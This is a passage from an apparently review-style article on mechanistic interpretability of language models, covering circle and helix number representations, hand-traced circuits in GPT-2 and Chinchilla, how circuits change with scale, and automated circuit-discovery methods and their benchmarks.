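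Much of this addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one layer. Zeroing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that layer only cut it to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that work on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains why one circle isn't enough. On a circle of period 5, the number 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but all four have different positions on the circle of period 20.

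The seven-day symmetry therefore helps explain the model much less than researchers might have expected. One explanation still covers four tasks, because the same neurons handle weekdays, months, hours and plain sums. But it leaves out how the model turns 14 into February, where many of its mistakes seem to arise. Patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of the month problems that the model got wrong.

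These circles also appear in how models represent plain numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe each number from 0 to 99 as a point on a generalised helix, made of a straight line for its size and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They calculated the activation that this formula predicts, patched it into the model in place of the real one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The largest effects at any layer were:

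| Task | Real activation | Helix | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 86% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 95% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 66% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 68% |

The helix needs only nine numbers, so 86% is a strong result for addition. But a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size did better than the helix on the last three tasks, so the number representations must contain something the helix leaves out. The tests used only problems the model had answered correctly, so they do not explain its errors.

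Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models add by rotating these helices, as in the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, 20 of the 448 attention heads account for about 84% of the heads' combined effect, mostly by moving the two numbers to the final position. MLP layers then build the helix for the sum. The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for each step of the rotation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark cite earlier work that attributes arithmetic in language models to separate heuristics.

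A language model can also use a curve for a task with no obvious arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku, made by Anthropic, can continue text wrapped to a fixed maximum width. To do this, it must count the characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that the model represents the count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Each feature in a family responds to a limited range of counts, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. Attention heads "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left in the line.

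Gurnee and colleagues supported this account with causal interventions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions. Once researchers have found the curve, they no longer need to explain each feature along it separately. However, the behaviour is narrow, and the explanation may not apply to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that size alone does not determine how well a model handles line breaks.

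Another risk of fitting a curve through a few points is that the parts in between may not correspond to anything in the model. According to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), moving an activation along the fitted weekday circle shifts the model's answer smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while moving it in a straight line makes the answer jump between non-adjacent days. This might suggest that the points between two days mean something, such as a time of day. Engels and colleagues had earlier found that "very late on Monday" sits slightly closer to Tuesday.

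Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little evidence for a continuous circle. When they moved an early activation around it at constant speed, the model's output barely changed near each day and then switched quickly to the next. Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. The seven days have distinct positions, but the space between them seems to be mostly empty. The spacing is also uneven, whereas exact symmetry would put neighbouring days 51.4 degrees apart.

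### Symmetry in the statistics of language

Nobody trained these models on a task with a built-in circle, so the circles must have another source. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to word counts. How often two months appear near each other, compared with chance, depends almost entirely on the number of months between them. If M(i, j) is this measure for months *i* and *j*, then

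M(i, j) = C(distance between i and j)

for some function C. The distance wraps around from December to January, so the table of values has the same repeating pattern as the weights between curve detectors. Simple word embedding models learn the main components of such a table, and for any table with this pattern the components are sines and cosines of the position. The two largest place the months in a circle.

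The predicted shapes closely match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. The months still form a circle when every sentence in which two of them appear together is deleted. This is because many other words also vary with the time of year, so each month's position can be recovered from its relation to them. The theory also covers sequences that do not wrap around, such as historical years, which it predicts lie along a rippled curve.

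This lets researchers predict some families of features from text before they examine a model. But the theory predicts how a model arranges its representations, which may not show how the model uses them. For example, Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but adds them as ordinary numbers.

### Facts without a pattern

Most of what a language model knows is not arranged in a cycle. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France does not help anyone work out that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and no transformation turns one fact into the other. Karkada and colleagues assume that no position in a family stands out strongly from the others, which is roughly true of months but fits famous people or chemical compounds poorly.

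These shapes may be rare. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2 and highlighted three circles, for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century. They could not tell whether their method had missed others, whether they had failed to interpret what it found, or whether few such features exist.

If symmetric structure is rare, it can save little work however strong the symmetry is. Suppose that a fraction *s* of a model's parameters belongs to symmetric families, and that one explanation covers *g* copies. The share of the work that remains is

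(1 − s) + s/g

With s = 0.1 and g = 50, this is 0.902, a saving of about 10%. For symmetry to reduce the work on the whole model 50-fold, as it did for the curve circuit, at least 98% of the parameters would have to belong to such families. Nobody seems to have measured *s* for a large language model, but a value near 98% seems very unlikely.

Looser regularities may cover more of the vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work on analogies, in which the step from "man" to "woman" resembles that from "king" to "queen". Such parallels arise when words combine several nearly independent attributes. Geography also has some structure, because researchers can read the latitude and longitude of cities from a model's activations with a linear formula. One explanation could cover how a model represents every location, although the model must still store where each city is.

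Different facts might also share the mechanism that retrieves them, as different kinds of sum share 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. An auditor could then study that mechanism once and treat the facts as entries in a table. This might be enough for a list of capital cities, but it would be less reassuring if the auditor were worried about a hidden exception, such as one name that makes the model behave differently.

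## Hand-analysed circuits in language models, from GPT-2 to Chinchilla

If most of a language model has no symmetry to exploit, researchers have to analyse its circuits one at a time. The best-known attempt is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. One of them opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small has about 120 million parameters and 12 layers, with 12 attention heads in each.

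Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 between the two scores. A simple rule would produce the same answers: list the names so far, drop any that appears twice, and output the one left.

### How GPT-2 small finds Mary

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of a component, but path patching changes only what one head sends to chosen later components. This separates the head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

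This led to 26 heads in seven classes, listed here roughly in the order in which they act:

| Class | Heads | Role in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy a record of "John" into the position of the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which gives the same information by another route |
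| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from that name |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Replace the name movers if a researcher removes them |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the right name. The researchers also fed names directly through each head's weights to check that the name movers copy whatever they attend to. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

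The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in activations from altered sentences. Let P be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. Let N be 1 if the name signal is correct, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. The gap between the two scores was then roughly

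2.31P + 0.99N

With both signals reversed, the formula gives a gap of −3.30, and the measured gap was −3.16. The model then favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal, so GPT-2 small mostly locates the repeated name and avoids that position.

### Three tests of the circuit

Faithfulness was the easiest test to pass. The researchers replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages, which removed information about who gave the drink to whom. The gap between the scores fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

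A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model does the same calculation twice in parallel, either copy is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but an explanation that mentions only one will be wrong about what happens when that copy fails. The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by the same amount. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when an algorithm chose heads one by one to make the difference between the circuit and the model as large as possible, that difference reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original gap. The whole model must therefore contain something useful that the circuit lacks.

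The backup heads show how easy it is to miss such things. Removing all three name movers should have ruined the model's performance, but the gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that this backup behaviour comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

Minimality, by contrast, requires that the circuit contain nothing irrelevant. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. Every head passed, though some changed the gap by only about 1%.

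They also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few heads with less focused attention. Its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. The larger circuit did better only on the completeness test, and the algorithm that searched for failures found them in both circuits. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the whole mechanism.

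The explanation did predict that if the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, but an auditor would want predictions of this kind.

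The 26 heads contain about 5 million parameters, 100 times as many as the curve circuit. But this comparison overstates the advance, because Cammarata and colleagues explained the curve circuit's individual weights, whereas Wang and colleagues treated each head as one unit and described what it does on sentences built from 15 templates. They left the MLPs running throughout and did not explain them, although the model fails the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. They also skipped some checks for lack of time. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, they again found a few heads that directly affect the answer, but some of these attended to neither name.

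### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

A year later, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model nearly 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. The researchers studied multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which require the model to know the answer and name the letter beside it. A 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, but reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. The researchers examined only how Chinchilla gets from the answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer.

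The standard methods still worked on Chinchilla. Because the final state of the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could use a single run to calculate how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the positive direct effect. When the researchers patched these 45 components from one question into another with a different correct letter, Chinchilla mostly gave the first question's correct letter.

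Lieberum and colleagues sorted most of the heads into four groups by where they attend:

- "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score.
- "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whatever the answer is.
- "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen a signal that is already there.

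Earlier in the network, "content gatherer" heads attend to the text of the right answer and move information about it to the final position. The "correct letter" heads use that information to find the matching letter.

To learn what that information is, the researchers examined the correct letter heads. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one, and attends where the two match. In these heads, the parts of the queries and keys that distinguish the four letters can be reduced to three dimensions without hurting performance. The keys form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each letter. The natural guess is that each corner represents a position in the list, such as first or second.

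That guess was only partly right, because the correct letter heads appear to combine general information about list position with something specific to the letters A to D. If they tracked only position, the labels should not matter. Changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference, but when random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

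Other results were harder to explain. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and almost every component seemed to do harm when the right answer was B. Lieberum and colleagues call their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory" and manual analysis "very labor intensive". They wanted future work to automate the analysis. Others have since built algorithms that search for circuits, and AI agents that label the circuits' parts. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, April 2026) still described circuit work on models much above 8 billion parameters as rare.

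The Chinchilla study also left open whether the model selects an answer before it identifies the corresponding letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found evidence that two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, do. They trained simple classifiers to read the chosen answer from the models' activations. Immediately after the last option, the classifiers could identify the chosen option, even when the researchers shuffled the letters. They could identify its letter only close to the point where the model outputs its answer.

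### Whether the algorithm recurs

Studying a small model would save a lot of work if larger models used the same algorithm. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used the Pythia models, whose developers published 154 snapshots of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. They traced circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks: the Mary and John task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year.

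For the Mary and John task, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the algorithm in the 160-million-parameter model by hand and found the same main steps as in GPT-2 small. They then measured how much each step contributed in other snapshots and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The contributions were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed. But all four tasks are easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

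Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, covers a wider range of models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Schiffman looks for a small set of directions in activation space that a task needs, rather than analysing individual heads. For the Mary and John task, all six models pass the relevant information through compact sets of directions at two sites. A matrix can describe the step from one site to the other, and a matrix fitted to one family of models also works in others.

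In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Schiffman trained three tiny transformers on the same task from different random starting points. Their weights had almost nothing in common, and the directions they used were nearly perpendicular. But after a change of coordinates, the activations along those directions had correlations near 0.99. This is good evidence that the same computation can recur in very different weights, which suggests why it helps to look past the components. Researchers would still have to find which heads carry out the computation in a new model.

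### Whether the same components carry it out

The same kinds of attention head mostly carry over, but the individual heads filling those roles change. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and performance held up. A label given to that head early in training would soon have been wrong, even though the description of the algorithm was still right.

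Circuits also differ between model families. Some heads lower the score of a name that has already appeared. In GPT-2 small these heads lower the score of the right answer, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong one. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model has no duplicate token heads in its circuit, although larger Pythia models do. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports larger differences among models with about a billion parameters. It warns that, if these differences persist at larger sizes, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4, and each model would need its own analysis.

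Shao and colleagues tested whether a small model's circuit can predict a larger one's. They scored the importance of every head and MLP layer in the small model and trained a matrix to convert these into scores for the large model. They then measured how well the large model performed with only its highest-scoring components intact. On multiple-choice questions, the circuit predicted for Llama-3 3B from the 1B model did as well as one found directly in the 3B model (0.48 against 0.47). For Llama-3 8B, the circuit predicted from the 1B model scored 0.51, half the 1.02 scored by the circuit found directly.

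An untrained matrix already scores 0.25, so even "half" overstates the result. Above that baseline, the prediction for the 8B model recovers about a third of what direct analysis finds. For Qwen-2.5, going from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the prediction recovers only about 6%. The good result for the 3B model is less impressive because direct analysis also did poorly on that model.

Part of the trouble may be that a task does not have a single circuit even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for versions of the same task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. The circuits' most important connections overlapped by 0.30 to 0.66 on average, where 1 means identical. In one case, a circuit found on one version reached 39% faithfulness on another, whose own circuit reached 93%. Wang and colleagues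 might not have found the same 26 heads in GPT-2 small if they had used other templates.

### Whether the circuit stays small

In Pythia, larger models tended to have larger circuits on all four tasks. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both the Mary and John task and verb agreement, and 0.9 for years. These figures come from only a handful of models, and a correlation doesn't show how fast circuits grow. If circuits grow more slowly than models do, each one still makes up a smaller share of a larger model.

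Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the type of attention matters more than size. In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values (the value is what the head copies from the place it attends to). In grouped-query attention, which most leading models now use because it saves memory, several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped kind, and counted how many heads had to be removed to destroy 80% of the performance on each task:

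| Model | Mary and John | Repeated random tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The fact column uses questions that every model in a family could answer. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper reports one head in a table but eight in the text. Pythia-160M could not do the random-token task to begin with.

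The contrast probably overstates how much easier the Qwen models are to understand. In these models, six or seven heads share each set of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts every head that uses it. The two families also differ in training data and in how they split text into tokens. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without shared keys and values.

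Finding a bottleneck is also different from finding a small circuit. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Many later computations may depend on that layer, so damage there could ruin a task without revealing how the model does it. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm, but this doesn't rule out a general dependence on the first layer.

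The Pythia rows show no steady growth with size. This seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues, but they counted the components needed to preserve 80% of the performance, while Venkatesh counted the heads needed to destroy it. Tigges and colleagues' count is closer to how much researchers would have to explain.

### Whether larger models are easier to read

Larger circuits might be manageable if each part were clearer, as Olah had hoped in 2021. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested the idea on nine image models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, including InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). For each of 767 units, they showed people images that activated it strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 responses.

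People answered correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, with little difference between models. Neither more parameters nor more training data helped, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. That figure of 80% came from the easiest version of the test, in which the new images were the most and least activating in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply.

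In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed that the comparison between models is flawed. They repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, so participants should have scored 50%. Participants instead scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, presumably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. Subtracting these baselines reverses the order of the two models, so small differences in the 2023 results mean little.

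Colin and colleagues then ran a different test on six newer models, using sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. This matters because superposition could have hidden an improvement in the earlier study. People saw examples of a feature and had to click where it would appear in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, a standard image classifier scored 86, while four general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 79.7. A model's performance on other tasks did not predict its score. A smaller classifier of the same kind scored 80.3, which hints that size helps, but this compares only one pair of models.

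These studies suggest that, at least in vision, features do not automatically become clearer as models improve. This may not hold for language models, which are often a thousand times larger, and the studies test whether people can recognise a feature rather than follow a circuit. Training seems to matter more than capability. DINOv3, whose training encourages features that respond to a small part of the image, scored 79.6, compared with 71 for its predecessor, DINOv2.

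## Automatic search for circuits

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by patching, studying the results and deciding what to patch next. Much of this work is repetitive, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote a program to do it. They describe the usual study of a circuit as three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide how finely to divide the model, and patch one connection after another to see which matter. The program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the third step.

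### A model as a graph

The search treats a model as a graph. The nodes are usually the attention heads and MLP layers, plus the input and the final output. Because every component reads the residual stream, an edge runs from every node to every later one. A head has three edges from each earlier node, one each for its queries, keys and values.

In GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers run from 0 to 11, the heads in layer *l* can read from 1 + 13*l* earlier nodes, and the MLP can also read from the 12 heads beside it. The edges are:

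- into heads: 12 × 3 × (1 + 14 + 27 + … + 144) = 36 × 870 = 31,320
- into MLPs: 13 + 26 + 39 + … + 156 = 1,014
- into the output: 1 + 12 × 13 = 157

The total is 32,491 edges, the same figure as in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). The same rule gives about 1.6 million edges for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and about 40 million for Chinchilla.

### How ACDC removes edges

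ACDC needs two sets of prompts. One set produces the behaviour, such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. In the other, corrupted set, something has changed so that the behaviour disappears. For this task, the start year ends in 01, which rules out almost nothing. The program then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the activations.
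2. Start at the output and move back towards the input. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time, beginning with those from the latest layers.
3. Replace what the edge carries with its corrupted value, leave all earlier replacements in place, and run the model on the original prompts.
4. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match.
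5. If the replacement increased the divergence by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

In symbols, if G is the full model and H is what remains of the graph, the program removes edge *e* when

D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit. Each test runs on a graph that has already lost other edges, so the order of the tests can affect the result, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' tasks.

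On the task with years, one run kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Conmy and colleagues count 262 edges in the circuit those researchers found, so the run recovered about a quarter of its edges and every type of component in it.

On the Mary and John task, an eight-minute run found nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26. It missed the heads that lower the right answer's score. A much lower threshold recovered some of those, in a circuit of 443 edges, but it also kept heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. These extra heads may be mistakes by the program, or they may be real parts of the circuit that Wang and colleagues missed, since their own tests showed that their circuit was incomplete.

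### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the model at least once for every edge it tests. A larger model has more edges, and each run takes longer. Chinchilla has about 1,200 times as many edges as GPT-2 small and nearly 600 times as many parameters, so the same search would need roughly 700,000 times as much computation.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Let M be the output measure, such as the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John", and let *a* be an activation. Then

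effect ≈ (patched activation − original activation) × gradient of M with respect to *a*

The gradient is the rate at which M changes as the activation changes, so the formula assumes that this rate stays constant up to the patched value. Training software already computes these gradients for every activation in one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges. They scored each edge by multiplying the change in the sending node's output by the gradient at the receiving node's input, then kept the edges with the largest scores.

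For a pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, patching every edge exactly takes 32,491 forward passes. The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward ones, so the total is equivalent to four:

32,491 ÷ 4 ≈ 8,100

For Llama-3.1-8B, the saving would be about 400,000-fold. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC takes about five hours for a single prompt on GPT-2 Large, while attribution patching takes under ten seconds.

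Syed and colleagues compared both methods' results with circuits that people had found by hand. The estimate did better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though the individual estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. An approximate score may be good enough to separate the few edges that matter from the thousands that don't. Syed and colleagues suggest using the estimate to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. Gu, Nair and colleagues used a later version of this idea in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), following attribution patching with a slower pruning method. They report that this took 46% less time without loss of faithfulness, and their method kept the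 S-inhibition heads that attribution patching alone drops from very small circuits.

### Where the estimate fails

The estimate can miss an important component if the gradient is zero at the original activation. Suppose M = ReLU(a − 1) and patching moves *a* from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but M is flat at a = 0, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero.

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. With five equal steps from 3 down to 0, the points are 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, so the estimate becomes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, close to the true effect. Hanna and colleagues used this in a method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It blends the input embeddings of the two prompts rather than each activation separately, so the same five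 steps work for every edge. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, for which ordinary attribution patching gives no information because the divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched model and every gradient there is zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching and EAP-IG differed most on subject-verb agreement. Attribution patching scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, and its circuits did not work at all until they contained about 1,000 edges. EAP-IG found that edge and produced faithful circuits. But on the Mary and John task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the gap between the two names as their measure, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

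Other researchers have tried to correct the estimate itself. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two situations in which attribution patching overlooks components that matter, and proposed a fix for each. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than to the patched component. They add the next term in the approximation:

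effect ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. If the extra term is nearly as large as the first term, the simple estimate is unreliable and a researcher should correct it. Applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Benchmarks

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on different tasks with different measures. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides a common test covering the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenging part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers also trained a fifth model to contain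 a known circuit, so that they could check the methods' answers directly.

The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the corrupted prompt's answer, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs exactly like the full model. Each method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. The other, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better:

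CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR rewards a circuit that does better than the full model, while CMD penalises it. For explaining a model, CMD is the more relevant score. Some of the CMD results were:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Colours, Llama | ARC easy, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
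| Attribution patching, heads and MLPs | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG was the best method on average over both scores, but plain attribution patching on edges did as well or better on several tasks. Exact patching was not always the best method. It scored 0.02 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the method is so slow that they could only run it on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge alone even though edges can act together.

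A method can get a nearly perfect CMD score of 0.01 even if its circuits are large. If its circuits recovered none of the model's performance below 1% of the edges and matched the model exactly above that size, its CMD would be about 0.01. In Llama-3.1-8B, 1% is about 16,000 edges, far more than anyone could study by hand.

A shared task later in 2025 added eight methods from three teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of several methods raised CPR for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team resampled the training prompts and dropped edges that helped on some samples and hurt on others. This matched or slightly improved the best CMD on several tasks, but did worse on the colour questions in Llama, scoring 0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.14.

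In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced an extended benchmark, MIB+, with added tasks such as verb agreement and sums with months, weekdays and hours. It also presented a search method that learns which components to keep. A month later, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, argued that a good circuit should do more than reproduce the behaviour. Removing it should destroy the behaviour, and should leave other tasks alone. They ranked attention heads on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with extra weight on small circuits. The average scores, where higher is better, were:

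| Method | Circuit reproduces the behaviour | Removal destroys it | Destruction minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, their new method | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

EAP-IG, the best method in 2025, comes last in this group. This comparison ranks whole heads rather than edges, but it suggests that the earlier result depends on the scoring. JuntaLearner patches sets of heads together and learns which sets matter most. Its average scores are barely better than exact patching's, and its clearer advantage is speed on the largest model. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching.

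Automatic searches over heads and edges have been demonstrated in models of up to about 9 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the 100 billion that Olah had in mind. Zhang and Wang scored components in models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B is the largest model in MIB, the shared task, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparison. Lieberum and colleagues studied a larger model, Chinchilla, but did much of the analysis by hand. Anthropic has traced graphs of learned features, rather than heads, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size it has not published.

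### What a faithfulness score depends on

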